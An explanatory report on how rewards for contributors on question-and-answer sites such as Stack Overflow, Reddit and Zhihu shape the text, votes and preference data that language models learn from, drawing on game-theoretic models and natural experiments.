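# How contributor incentives on question-and-answer sites affect what language models learn as expertise

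## How answers from online forums reach language models

On question-and-answer sites, people post questions and other users answer them, mostly without pay. Stack Overflow, which opened in 2008, is the largest for computer programming. Quora and the Chinese site Zhihu cover almost any subject, and many people use the discussion forum Reddit in the same way. These sites hold a great deal of practical advice, and the companies that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) use it in several ways.

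People who answer strangers' questions online often get points next to their names, a better chance at a job, customers, or sometimes money. These rewards help keep the platforms going, but they can also shape what people write, because the answer that earns the most is sometimes not the right one. Developers train language models on these answers and often treat votes as a sign of quality. How much contributors' rewards affect what a model presents as expert knowledge is an open question, and researchers have mostly studied parts of it separately.

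### How an answer platform works

On Stack Overflow, a question has a title, a body and a few tags that name its topic, and other users can post answers beneath it. Readers vote each post up or down, and its score is its upvotes minus its downvotes (*Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow*, 2026). The site shows the score beside the post and uses votes to rank what people see (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, *Good Question!*, 2026). The person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. If the question gets no good reply, they can also offer a bounty, a prize of 50 to 500 of their own points.

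These signals come from people who know different things. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), a study of what makes people prefer one text to another, treats acceptance, bounties and votes as three separate kinds of judgement. The asker has often tried the answer on a real problem, while a voter may only have read it. Timing also affects the signals. According to the same study, earlier answers collect votes and acceptance simply because they have been there longer. Earlier research summarised in *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* (2025) found that acceptance then draws more votes to the accepted answer, even when another answer had scored as well before.

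Votes on Stack Overflow add up to a reputation score for each account. An upvote on an answer earns its author 10 points, as it did in the site's first design. According to co-founder Joel Spolsky's *A Dusting of Gamification* (Joel on Software, 2018), a downvote in that design took away only 2 points, and the voter lost 1 point to discourage abuse. An accepted answer earns 15 points, according to the software consultancy Tandem. Upvotes on questions have also been worth 10 points since 2019, when Stack Overflow applied the new value to old votes as well (*We're Rewarding the Question Askers*).

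Users also gain privileges as they earn points. They normally need 15 points to upvote and 125 to downvote, though Stack Overflow (2025) has introduced "free votes" for people who have not reached those thresholds. *RAG-Reflect* (2026) explains that users with 2,000 points can edit other people's posts directly, while newer users can only suggest changes for review. Users at the highest levels can use many of the same tools as moderators. People whose answers have won votes therefore have more say over which other answers stay up and in what form.

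Few contributors answer questions regularly. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) examines the roughly 927,000 people who posted on Stack Overflow in the year before ChatGPT's release. About 95% had posted fewer than ten times, and only 2.2% had posted at least ten times and mostly answers.

Reddit's system is looser. Posts and comments have scores, and each account has a running total called karma, but one upvote does not equal one point of karma because Reddit applies its own formula to votes, according to the technology site Android Authority. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of what earns positive feedback on Reddit, treats a high score as a sign that a community approved of a post, but not as a guarantee that the post is accurate.

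### What contributors stand to gain

Many people answer because they enjoy helping or because explaining is good practice. Wachs and colleagues list both among the motives found in earlier research. Four other motives matter more here because each can reward an answer for something other than being correct.

Of contributors' motives, status is the one the point system serves most directly. Voters reward what they can judge quickly, so a short, confident answer that arrives first may beat a careful one that arrives the next day. Answering a question that thousands of people share also earns far more points than answering an obscure one, however hard the obscure one is. Some users bypass readers' opinions altogether by forming voting rings, groups that upvote one another's posts. *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues, 2021) found that voting rings were the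 most commonly reported kind of reputation fraud.

Some users earn the same points to impress employers. In September 2026 Stack Overflow brought back a profile feature meant to show a programmer's proven skills, and the sample profile in *(Re)introducing Developer Story* (2026) includes a reputation total and a count of people helped. An employer who glances at those totals learns little about whether any one answer was right, which favours posting many answers. The career motive can also weaken. Users cut the activity that earns them reputation by roughly 24% after finding a new job, according to earlier work cited in *The Changing Global Division of Labor in Software* (2026). An answer whose author has lost interest may stay online long after the software it describes has changed.

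A seller's answer can be accurate in every sentence and still mislead by leaving out a cheaper rival product. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* reports that brands are now also opening Reddit accounts partly to supply content to chatbots.

Direct payment is rarer, but Reddit has programmes that pay contributors, which the trade publication Search Engine Journal describes as closely tied to karma. Contributors have a reason to produce more of whatever the payment formula counts, whether that is votes, views or posts. Money may also change who writes, since the research that Wachs and colleagues review suggests that it tends to crowd out the wish to help for its own sake.

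### One answer, four routes

Suppose that in 2013 somebody asks on Stack Overflow how to create a file in Python without overwriting an existing one. Ten minutes later, a user named Dana suggests using `os.path.exists` to check whether the file exists and, if it doesn't, opening it for writing. The code is short and works when the asker tries it, and the asker accepts the answer.

Dana's answer also has a flaw. If another program creates the file between the check and the opening, Dana's code erases what that program wrote. Two years later, someone posts a safer answer that uses Python's "x" mode, which creates the file in a single step and reports an error if it already exists. By then, few people are voting. Dana's answer ends up with 40 upvotes and 2 downvotes, a score of 38, and has earned Dana 40 × 10 + 15 − 2 × 2 = 411 points. The safer answer has a score of 9. Nobody cheated, and Dana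 may have believed the code was sound.

This page can reach a model most directly as training text. Stack Overflow publishes its posts in bulk and also licenses a collection of more than 58 million questions and answers, with feedback from users and moderators attached. Wachs and colleagues note that Stack Overflow's network of sites supplies about 3.4 times as much text by weight as Wikipedia in The Pile, a widely used collection of training text from 2020. During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the real continuation more likely. Training on Dana's post therefore makes the model slightly more likely to suggest `os.path.exists` in reply to questions about creating files.

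The safer answer has the same kind of effect. The difference between scores of 38 and 9 doesn't directly affect what the model learns this way unless the developer drops low-scoring posts or includes the scores beside them. The number of copies matters more. If bloggers and other programmers have pasted Dana's lines into hundreds of pages, the lines appear hundreds of times in the training data unless the developer removes duplicates.

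Most of the Stack Overflow text available for training is old. Programmers asked 207,000 questions there in March 2014 and only 1,304 in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026). A model trained on the site today therefore learns mainly from answers written when many more people were competing for points.

Dana's answer can also influence a model that never trains on it. The web contains far more text than developers want to use, so they build a quality filter, a small program that scores pages and discards those with low scores. The filter needs examples of good text, and some developers have used highly voted forum posts. If Dana's answer is among the examples, the filter learns from its style, which combines a direct reply, a plain explanation and a few lines of code. It may then keep a database tutorial written in the same style and discard a dry but accurate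 technical specification. The filter can't detect the flaw in the file-handling code because it learns which wording tends to appear in good examples and doesn't run code.

Votes affect models most directly when developers turn them into preference pairs, each made of two answers to the same question and a label showing which is preferred. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected such pairs from Reddit, Quora and Stack Exchange, the parent network of Stack Overflow. They picked two replies to a post at random and labelled the one with more net votes as preferred. Under this rule, Dana's answer, with 38 votes to the other's 9, would be labelled as preferred.

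A preference model learns from these labels to give any answer a number. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns two such numbers into a prediction. If *d* is the first answer's number minus the second's, the predicted chance that people prefer the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−d)).

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the winning answer. Suppose the preference model initially rates the safer answer 2 points above Dana's. It then gives Dana's answer a 12% chance of winning, and the penalty is 2.13. The penalty would fall to 0.69 if the model rated the two equally, and to 0.13 if it rated Dana's 2 points higher, so training pushes the model towards the flawed answer. A developer can then use the preference model to train a chatbot, by having the chatbot write several replies to a question and making the high-rated ones more likely. One pair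 hardly matters among the about 15 million that Wang and colleagues used, but a habit that affects many pairs, such as voters settling on the first answer that works, could matter much more.

AI search can use a page even if the model was never trained on it. When a user asks how to create a file safely, the system finds relevant web pages and writes a reply from some of them. If it fetches Dana's page, it may repeat the accepted answer at the top, or it may use the safer answer further down or a comment that warns of the flaw. An edit to the page can change the reply as soon as the system fetches the new version, whereas a model trained on the old text keeps what it learned until someone retrains it. Reddit was the second most cited site, after YouTube, when the marketing firm Profound analysed more than a billion citations by AI systems in September and October 2025, Axios reported. It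 accounted for 6.3% of citations by the search service Perplexity and 1.2% of ChatGPT's.

In a company statement reprinted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community describes the site's content as "human-validated" and useful for both training models and retrieval. The validation of Dana's answer consisted of one asker's successful test and 40 upvotes.

### Forum posts as expert testimony

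Philosophers use the word testimony for what people come to believe because somebody told them. Most of what people know outside their own field is testimony, and they can test it by asking where the speaker trained, asking a follow-up question, or looking for a reason the speaker might lie. A reader of Dana's post could open Dana's profile or comment to ask what happens when two programs run at once.

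A model in training has none of these checks. It treats a forum post as expert testimony in the sense that the post makes it more likely to give the same advice, although nothing in training has established that the author knew the subject. Only indirect cues can separate a good author from a bad one. Wording is always present, and a confident, well-organised post resembles posts by people who did know the subject. The source is a cue if the text includes a site name or web address, and votes are a cue if a developer has used them to choose or label the text. Repetition also has an effect, even when every copy comes from a single mistake.

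People rely on the same cues and make similar errors. *The Influence of Code Comments on the Perceived Helpfulness of Stack Overflow* cites research in which acceptance marks, scores and reputation misled programmers into using insecure code. Stack Overflow's *Why community-validated data matters more than ever* argues that models trained on poor data cannot distinguish correct solutions from almost correct ones. The company benefits from that argument because it sells training data, but Dana's answer is the kind of case the argument describes.

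An AI system with access to a computer can partly check its programming advice by running the code it recommends. However, the fault in Dana's code appears only when two programs collide, so an ordinary test would miss it. Advice on which running shoes to buy can't be tested this way, so the system has to rely more on indirect cues.

### The chain from incentive to model

The whole process is a causal chain with four parts:

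incentive → text → selection → model

Incentives on a question-and-answer site affect who answers, what they write and how they vote. Selection, including by votes, filters, licences and search rankings, then determines which text reaches a language model and how much weight it gets. That text influences what the model tells its users.

Most studies test only one link between contributor incentives and what a model learns. Wachs and colleagues tested the first, whether feedback leads people to write more answers. In 2022 they gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow and followed 22,856 users. For the median user, who had 15 points, one upvote raised reputation by 67%. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the users who received upvotes had answered someone else's question, compared with 16.3% of the rest. A second upvote had no additional effect. Because the upvotes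 were random, the difference is good evidence that feedback leads people to write more answers, but the experiment did not measure whether those answers were correct. Wang and colleagues tested the last link, what a preference model learns from votes, using existing votes without testing what influenced them.

Combining such results takes care because an effect at one stage can disappear at the next. For example, a voting ring that raises a bad answer's score from 2 to 30 can reverse a preference pair, but it may make no difference when a developer trains on every answer regardless of score.

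## What economic models predict about rewards for answers

Economists and computer scientists use game theory to study how rewards affect answers. They assume that each contributor does whatever brings the largest payoff given what the others do, and look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could get a larger payoff by changing only their own. They can use such a model to prove that a reward rule produces good answers under stated assumptions, but not that real contributors behave as assumed.

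### Answering at once or holding back

Jain, Chen and Parkes (2014), in *Designing incentives for online question-and-answer forums*, studied when people choose to answer. In their model, several users each know a different fact relevant to a question, and each picks one round in which to post. A later post includes everything posted before it, so answers only get better. The asker has a private standard, closes the question as soon as an answer meets it, and then hands out points. Posting takes no effort, and each user wants as many points as possible.

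Yahoo! Answers gave its points to a single best answer. How well that rule works depends on how the facts that different users know combine. The facts may be substitutes, meaning each new one adds less than the last, as when someone wants one place to have lunch and gets three suggestions. Suppose three users know one fact each. One fact is worth 3 to the asker, two are worth 5 and three are worth 6, and the total value the asker needs to be satisfied is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 6. If all three users post at once, they are certain to satisfy the asker, and each has a 1/3 chance of getting the points. A user who waits can win only if the other two facts fall short, which has a 1/6 chance, so everyone posts immediately.

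Facts can also be complements, where each new one adds more than the last. For example, the steps of a repair are of little use until the list is complete. Suppose one, two and three facts are now worth 1, 3 and 6. If two users post at once, they satisfy the asker only half the time, so a third who waits has a 1/2 chance of winning, compared with 1/3 if all three post together. Jain and colleagues proved that in the only equilibrium everyone waits until the last round.

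Spreading the points more widely can encourage prompt answers. If the asker gives a full point to each of the two latest contributors, posting at once with the others is worth 2/3 of a point, while waiting is still worth 1/2. Prompt answering becomes an equilibrium, although waiting together remains one. With these numbers, the new rule also makes waiting an equilibrium for the lunch question, where a single prize had worked well. Dividing one point according to the value each fact added avoids this side effect, but requires the asker to judge every contribution. Jain and colleagues proved that no rule meeting three conditions they consider reasonable (anonymity, monotonicity and time-invariance) makes prompt answering the only equilibrium for every kind of question.

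All these results assume that nobody posts anything false, that every contribution adds value, and that the asker recognises that value. The model can therefore account for delay, but not for a flawed answer that satisfies the asker, like Dana's.

### Attention as a reward for effort

Ghosh and McAfee (2012), in *Crowdsourcing with Endogenous Entry*, looked at effort instead of timing. Their players are potential contributors of equal ability, who decide whether to post and how good to make the answer. The site ranks the answers correctly from best to worst and gives each position some amount of attention. If an answer of quality *q* comes in position *i*, its author's payoff is

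aᵢ − c(q),

where aᵢ is the attention that goes to that position and c(q) is the cost of writing the answer. Better answers cost more. Even a worthless one costs something, because its author has to read the question first, and people who post nothing get zero.

Ghosh and McAfee proved that quality improves when every position except the last gets as much attention as possible. The last position should get just enough to make up for the effort of writing the worst possible answer. In practice, that roughly means showing every answer except the worst.

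A case with two contributors shows why. Suppose first place is worth 10, posting an answer costs 1, and each unit of quality costs 1 more. If second place is worth 5, someone can post junk, come last and still gain 4. The average quality in equilibrium is then 2.5. Cutting second place to 1 removes that gain and raises the average to 4.5. Cutting it further to 0 leaves the average quality of posted answers at 4.5, but each contributor now skips the question a tenth of the time.

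Unlike attention, points are a reward that a site can move freely between contributors. For rewards of this kind, Ghosh and McAfee found that charging everyone a small fee to answer and giving the proceeds to the winner can improve the best answer. Subsidising people to take part does not improve the best answer, although it may improve the average.

Real sites have to rely on votes to rank answers. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Rank-Order Mechanisms for User-Generated Content* (Ghosh and Hummel, 2014) proves that under this kind of ranking, even the lowest quality in equilibrium approaches the best possible as the available attention grows without limit. Ranking also outperforms dividing attention in proportion to positive votes.

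Some evidence suggests that contributors respond to attention. Srinivasan (2023) used bots to add AI-written comments to randomly chosen Reddit posts and found that the attention led people to produce more, but with rapidly diminishing returns. The upvote experiment by Wachs and colleagues, in which a second vote had no additional effect, fits this pattern.

The models' assumptions about voting and timing are harder to defend. In *Social Computing and User-generated Content*, a survey of this research, Ghosh (2012) points out that the models assume votes reflect quality, even though the voters are often competing contributors. The models also assume that everyone posts at the same time, whereas on many sites people arrive one after another and see what others have written.

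### When a fast answer beats a correct one

When answers arrive at different times, votes can reward speed even if every voter is honest. Suppose 70 people read a question on the first day and 30 read it later. One contributor posts a mediocre answer within minutes, and another posts a correct, tested answer a day later. On the first day, 40% of readers upvote the only answer they can see. Later readers can compare the two, and 20% upvote the fast answer while 70% upvote the correct one. At 10 points per upvote, as on Stack Overflow, the fast answer earns 340 points and the correct one earns 210.

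| | Fast answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Upvotes on the first day | 28 | 0 |
| Upvotes after the first day | 6 | 21 |
| Points if all upvotes count | 340 | 210 |
| Points if only later upvotes count | 60 | 210 |

Readers who saw both answers favoured the correct one by 21 votes to 6, yet it earned 130 fewer points than the fast one. Making upvotes worth 20 points would only double the gap. The correct answer would earn more if the site awarded points only for votes that arrive after the first day, when both answers are on the page. A developer who builds a preference pair from total votes would rank the fast answer higher, since it leads by 34 to 21, and counting only the later votes would reverse that ranking too.

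Under the new rule, people can still earn more by rushing. If someone can write six fast answers in the time one correct answer takes, the fast ones earn 6 × 60 = 360 points and the correct one earns 210. An entry fee like the one in Ghosh and McAfee's model would counter this because it applies to every answer. With a fee of 40 points, the six fast answers would earn a net 120 points and the correct one 170. But the median user in the experiment by Wachs and colleagues could not have covered the fee.

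### Badges

Sites also reward contributors with badges, small marks of achievement on a user's profile. Stack Overflow awards many of them for reaching a fixed total, while Amazon and Yahoo! Answers have rewarded people for being among the top contributors. Easley and Ghosh (2016), in *Incentives, gamification, and game theory*, compared the two designs. Their players differ in ability and choose whether to take part and how hard to work. Cheng, in slides on the paper titled *Incentives, Gamification, & Game Theory*, gives a player's payoff as

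v × p − C(n),

where *v* is the value of the badge, *p* is the chance of winning it and C(n) is the cost of *n* units of effort. People stay away if they could do better elsewhere.

When a site awards a badge for meeting a fixed standard, a standard that is too low leads people to do less than they otherwise might, and one that is too high drives them away. A badge for top contributors always attracts somebody, so it is safer when the site doesn't know what standard to set. The site should fix the number of winners in advance, because rewarding a percentage of participants can leave the game without an equilibrium. Cheng notes that the model assumes everyone values the badge equally.

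Anderson, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2013), in *Steering User Behavior with Badges*, modelled a single user over time. This user has a preferred mix of activities, such as asking, answering, voting and doing things away from the site. At each step,

value = badges held + θ × expected value after the next action − cost of departing from the preferred mix,

where θ is the chance that the user stays on the site for another action. The model predicts that people do more of whatever earns a badge as they get close to it, then go back to their old habits. It also favours distant targets. In one calculation, a user who would have performed the rewarded action about 5 times without a badge responded best to a badge set at 75.

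Anderson and colleagues checked these predictions against Stack Overflow's records from 2008 to 2010. They studied two badges, one for voting 300 times and another for 600 votes on questions. Users voted more in the days before they earned either badge, then returned to voting less almost immediately afterwards. Users approaching the second badge also voted less on answers, but they asked and answered questions at fairly steady rates.

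The check therefore supports a prediction about voting but provides little evidence about whether badges improve answers. Users' votes on questions were significantly more positive before they earned the 600-vote badge than after it, which suggests that some were voting to reach the total. This raises a concern about using those votes to measure quality, since they may partly reflect the pursuit of the badge.

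Later work also cast doubt on how many people badges influence. *The Phantom Steering Effect in Q&A Websites* (2020) fitted a new statistical model to thousands of Stack Overflow users and estimated that only about 20% responded to badges, while most of the others contributed a lot regardless. Lining up users' histories by the day they earned a badge can create an apparent surge in activity, because everyone must have been active on that day and people tend to be active in bursts. By contrast, *Game for Brainstorm* found that badges increased the quantity and quality of contributions, although offering a wide variety of badges discouraged people from sharing more.

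### Model developers join the game

Developers of language models have reason to care why people write. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, argue that heavy reliance on outside rewards makes data less natural, because people start working for the reward and take shortcuts. Their main evidence comes from psychology. In a 1973 experiment, preschool children who liked drawing and had been promised a reward drew less in their free time once the rewards stopped. Their drawings also received slightly lower ratings than those of children who had expected no reward. Santy and colleagues see the same pattern in online marketplaces for paid data work, where some workers now hand their tasks to chatbots. They suggest collecting data through games and other activities that people already enjoy.

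The argument is plausible, but no formal model supports it, and *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* does not test any answer platform. The drawing experiment measured what happened after a reward ended, whereas Stack Overflow keeps awarding points. Santy and colleagues also treat Reddit and Wikipedia as largely free of outside incentives, counting badges and reputation as minor ones. That view is hard to apply to a site like Stack Overflow, where reputation also brings privileges.

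Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, propose a trade between a model developer and a forum. The developer sends the forum questions that its model handles badly, and the forum publishes the ones likely to interest its users. The developer gets expert answers to learn from and the forum regains some traffic. The trade involves no money, because payment might make unpaid contributors feel exploited and leave the forum dependent on the developer. *Strategic Content Creation with GenAI* (2025) instead models a platform that shares its AI revenue with creators who let its AI use their work.

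Fono and colleagues tested the trade in a simulation using a year of real questions from five Stack Exchange communities. Each week the developer could submit 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50. The developer valued questions by their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and the forum valued them by page views. The average correlation between the two measures was close to zero (−0.064).

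A developer that sent the most perplexing questions got 38–50% of the benefit it could have had if both sides had shared all their information, and the forum got 25–31%. When the developer also learned to predict which questions the forum would accept, its share rose to 51–63% and the forum's to 58–70%. The full-information benchmark is an estimate. The one theorem in *From Competition to Collaboration* is that finding the best joint choice of questions is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

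The simulation didn't include people answering questions or models learning from the answers. It measured perplexity on the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each question, so a high value could reflect odd wording or a gap in knowledge. Page views indicate interest in a question, but not whether anyone answered it correctly. The results suggest that the trade is feasible for a developer and a forum with these goals, but they don't show that it would improve a model's expertise.

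### Contributors who profit elsewhere

In the models of points and badges, the platform provides every reward a contributor can win. Real contributors may also seek rewards from outside the platform. Jain and colleagues mention a survey of 26 users of Knowledge-iN, South Korea's largest question-and-answer site, in which promoting a personal business was among the motives.

The rule changes that worked in the example above may not deter a seller like this. Suppose the fast answer recommends a product, two of its 100 readers buy it, and the author earns a $30 commission on each sale. The author makes $60 whether the site awards 340 points or 60 points, and a 40-point fee would hardly matter to them.

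The attention models can accommodate a seller more easily because they do not depend on why people want to be seen. However, they describe quality with a single number and assume that votes follow it. A seller can gain votes by making an answer more persuasive without making it more accurate, or by joining a voting ring. Giving the top answer more attention then increases the reward for doing either.

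## Natural experiments on pay, careers and the arrival of chatbots

In May 2016 Zhihu introduced Zhihu Live, a feature that let contributors charge admission to live talks, while their written answers stayed free. Economists call a change like this a natural experiment, because an outside event alters what some people stand to gain and researchers can compare them with people it affected less. Other studies have followed programmers who found new jobs and forums that lost questions to ChatGPT. Nearly all of these studies judge answers by votes, acceptance or length, so they are better evidence of how much people wrote than of whether their answers were correct.

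### Free answers as advertising for paid talks

In *Monetary Incentives and Knowledge Spillover*, Wang, Li and Hui (2022) compared all 2,240 people who hosted at least one talk in the first two years of Zhihu Live with 4,467 people who hosted none. Both groups wrote fewer free answers over time. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST), monthly answers fell by 18.3% among hosts and by 32.8% among non-hosts.

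Those raw figures could mislead, because hosts differed from other users before anyone could charge for a talk. The earliest hosts had been on Zhihu 36% longer than non-hosts, on average, and their answers had drawn more upvotes. To account for this, Wang, Li and Hui used coarsened exact matching, which sorts people into broad bands for each trait and compares hosts only with non-hosts in the same bands. They matched on answers per month, answer length, upvotes per answer and time on the site. After matching, the earliest hosts had been on Zhihu only 2% longer than the matched non-hosts.

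The study then used a difference-in-differences calculation, which subtracts the change among non-hosts from the change among hosts. This removes the effect of anything that discouraged both groups equally, such as a general loss of interest in Zhihu. In the short run, hosts wrote 9.4% to 40.8% more free answers than matched non-hosts, and the effect was larger for people who began hosting later. Over the full two years, the difference was 10.7%, according to the study's *Online Appendix*.

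Free answers helped sell talks on Zhihu because listeners had to pay before hearing anything and could judge a speaker only by what that person had already written. The answers also helped because Zhihu announced talks to people who had upvoted the speaker's earlier posts. Speakers with better reputations could charge more and drew larger audiences.

The timing fits this explanation. Wang, Li and Hui found an increase of about 14% when they counted from each host's first talk and about 23% when they counted from two months earlier, which suggests that hosts had started building an audience in advance. In three of the four groups, hosts who charged more than the default fee also increased their answers more than cheaper hosts did, though the two were almost level in the last group. The fee comparison is weaker evidence than the timing, because hosts set their own fees and an ambitious person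 might both charge more and write more.

*Understanding Users' Content Contribution Behavior When Knowledge Can Be Priced* (Cong, Zhao and Zhang, 2025) studied the same launch and found that participants timed their free answers around their paid events and chose related topics. People with few followers did this most. The quarter of participants with the most followers hardly changed how many answers they wrote as an event approached, presumably because they already had an audience. An earlier study of Zhihu's paid feature, *Spillover Effects of Financial Incentives on Non-Incentivized User Engagement* (Kuang, Huang and colleagues, 2019), also found that the feature increased voluntary sharing but had no significant effect on how much people sought knowledge from others.

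The size of the effect is much less certain. HKUST (2026) gives Cong and colleagues' main result as an increase of about 88% in free answers relative to non-participants. That figure comes from nearly 51,000 users, among whom participants averaged 8,374 followers and non-participants 1,316. When Cong and colleagues compared matched pairs instead, the increase shrank to about 50%, according to the study's *Web Appendices* (2024). The choice of formula matters even more, since analysing the logarithm of the answer count, which is closer to what Wang, Li and Hui did, cuts the unmatched estimate from 88% to about 19%. Free answers rose relative to the comparison group in all of these estimates.

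Matching also can't rule out unmeasured differences between hosts and non-hosts, because people chose whether to host. Cong and colleagues calculated that a hidden trait could account for their result if it raised the odds of joining by about 80% and also led people to write more. Ambition could plausibly do both. Non-hosts are also an imperfect comparison group, since some may have written less because hosts were taking more of the readers' attention. The studies therefore support a conclusion about people who wanted to sell talks, but not about what would happen if Zhihu paid everyone who answers.

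### Did the extra answers get worse?

Wang, Li and Hui found no significant short-run change in the quality of hosts' answers. They measured quality mainly by an answer's length in characters and its number of upvotes, neither of which shows whether the answer is correct.

Wang, Li and Hui also had 147 crowd workers rate 39,328 answers from one group of hosts and their matches, without seeing who wrote each answer or how many votes it had. The workers scored each answer from 1 to 5 on criteria that included relevance, clarity and accuracy. The paid feature raised the average by 0.031 points, well within the margin of error. This is the closest any of these studies comes to checking correctness, but it is a weak check, because the workers were screened for agreement with one another, not for knowledge of the subject, and a single score covered all the criteria.

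The scores correlated more strongly with answer length (0.62) than with upvotes (0.38). The *Online Appendix* takes the correlation with length as evidence that length is a good indicator of quality. That correlation could equally mean that people who don't know a subject give high marks to long answers about it.

Articles, which are posts on a subject the writer chooses, show the sales motive more plainly. About 16% of hosts' articles had "live" or its Chinese equivalent in the title or linked to a talk. Hosts wrote more articles than matched non-hosts, but most of the increase disappeared when Wang, Li and Hui excluded these promotional articles. A developer who collects text from Zhihu also collects these advertisements unless a filter removes them.

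The benefits also faded for people who soon gave up hosting. In the earliest group, those who quit hosting but stayed on Zhihu were writing 19% fewer answers than matched non-hosts by the end of the two years, and each answer drew 33% fewer upvotes. Having nothing left to advertise would explain why they returned to their old habits, but not why they fell below the comparison group. Wang, Li and Hui suggest that pay had crowded out the wish to help for free. Disappointing sales don't seem to be the reason, because hosts who had earned a lot relative to their reputation cut back at least as much as those who had earned little. The comparison can't rule out that people who stop giving talks may also have less time for Zhihu in general.

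### When the answer itself is for sale

On Fenda, a Chinese app that also opened in May 2016, users paid for the answer itself. An asker chose an expert and paid the price that expert had set, and the expert replied with a one-minute voice recording. Anyone else could listen for 1 yuan (about $0.14), which the asker and the expert split. Whale, an American service launched that September, worked similarly but with video. Jan, Wang and colleagues collected about 212,000 answers from Fenda and 9,200 from Whale for *Analyzing Payment-Driven Targeted Q&A Systems* (2018).

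Pay attracted people with recognised expertise. Fenda had verified 4,370 experts, including doctors, entrepreneurs and film stars. Jan and colleagues estimated that these experts, 0.44% of users, had supplied about a quarter of all answers on the app. Health brought in the most money. The average wait for an answer was 10.4 hours on Fenda and 23.6 on Whale, compared with 58 on Stack Overflow, though a one-minute recording takes less work than tested code. Unpaid contributors on Yahoo! Answers were faster than those on Fenda or Whale, at 8.25 hours.

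Within each service, people who charged more did not answer significantly faster or slower. A deadline may have mattered more than the price. Fenda refunded askers who got no answer within 48 hours, and only 0.7% of the answers arrived later than that.

The listening fee created a less welcome incentive, because askers could make money by putting questions to cheap but popular experts. A group of 111 people, or 0.13% of askers, posted 11% of questions. One of them asked more than 1,300 in two months and earned $194.20. Other users appeared to work in pairs. In one case, a single asker posted 309 of the 435 questions that one answerer received, at an unusually low price, which made the answerer look popular to paying listeners. The answerer earned about $690 and the asker $244. Like a voting ring, the pair created a false signal of demand, but on Fenda the reward was cash.

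Jan and colleagues had no data from before payment began and no unpaid version of either app to compare, so their study describes how people behaved under a payment scheme but doesn't isolate the effect of money. They didn't assess whether the answers were right. Some of the earlier studies they review found that payment improved quality, while others found only faster replies. Listeners had to pay for Fenda's recordings, as readers do for some answers on Quora's subscription service, whereas the free answers that promoted Zhihu talks were public.

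### After a contributor finds a job

People who find a new job have less need to impress employers, but they may also have less time, and either change could lead them to answer fewer questions. Xu, Nian and Cabral (2014) separated these explanations in *What Makes Geeks Tick?*, an early draft of their study, by comparing answers with edits. Upvoted answers earn reputation, but the draft treats edits to other people's posts as earning none. A shortage of time should reduce both activities, while a weaker career motive should mainly reduce answers.

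The draft of *What Makes Geeks Tick?* followed 780 active users in the United States who changed jobs with a gap of no more than a month. All had profiles on Stack Overflow Careers, a recruitment site where employers could see their contributions. Stack Overflow invited people to join the site based partly on those contributions. In the published version, activity that earns reputation fell by 23.7% after a job change, and other activity fell by 7.4%. If the 7.4% fall reflects the loss of time, the remaining 16.3 percentage points of the larger fall measure the effect of the career motive.

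That subtraction works only if a new job would otherwise affect both activities equally, and it might not. An edit can take a minute, while an answer may take an hour, so a busy person could give up answers first even without thinking about future employers. A new job might also use a programming language in which the person has less to offer. Xu, Nian and Cabral report evidence against the second possibility and some other explanations, including a change in the mix of users. However, people who expect to change jobs again still have a reason to keep up their profiles, which would make the estimate too low.

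The draft found no significant change in the average number of votes per answer around the job change, so the prospect of a job seems to have led people to write more answers of about the same popularity. The result covers people with public career profiles and can't be generalized to everyone on the site. It also doesn't show whether answers written to impress an employer were more or less accurate than the others.

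### ChatGPT and the loss of questions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which indirectly changed contributors' incentives. People who could get an instant reply from a chatbot had less need to post questions, so contributors had fewer chances to earn points.

Stack Overflow had already been shrinking for years before ChatGPT's release, so a simple before-and-after count would overstate ChatGPT's effect. In *Are Large Language Models a Threat to Digital Public Goods?*, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2023) compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose main users had no official access to ChatGPT. The other two were mathematics forums, chosen because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Relative to these sites, weekly posts on Stack Overflow fell by about 16% on average over the first six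 months after the release, and the gap had grown to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell more than the site average.

The comparison sites make the result much more convincing than a graph of Stack Overflow alone, but some of their users also had access to ChatGPT. Some people in Russia and China reached it through virtual private networks, which would make the estimate too small. Stack Overflow also banned AI-generated posts soon after the release, so the fall could include posts that the ban removed or discouraged. The study was later published as *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024). Mathematics forums could not serve as a comparison in a study today because models are now strong at mathematics.

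The decline since then has been far larger than any of these estimates. Questions averaged about 75,000 a month in the two years around ChatGPT's release, according to data from Kim and colleagues. The July 2026 total that Huxiu reported is less than 2% of that. No comparison group separates the effect of chatbots from the effects of other changes in those years, including a forum becoming less useful as people leave.

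### Who left, and what remains

Burtch and colleagues compared Stack Overflow with Reddit in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*. According to *Beyond Code* (2025), a study of language models in software development, questions on Stack Overflow fell, but Reddit showed no such effect. According to the summary in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026), the losses came mainly from newer users with few ties to the community. People who come to a site partly for company still have a reason to stay when a chatbot can answer their questions.

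Established users also changed their behavior. Kim and colleagues sorted them by their habits in the year before ChatGPT and followed them for a year afterwards. People who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers, but askers accepted a larger share of them. People who had mostly asked questions wrote more answers, and askers accepted a smaller share of them.

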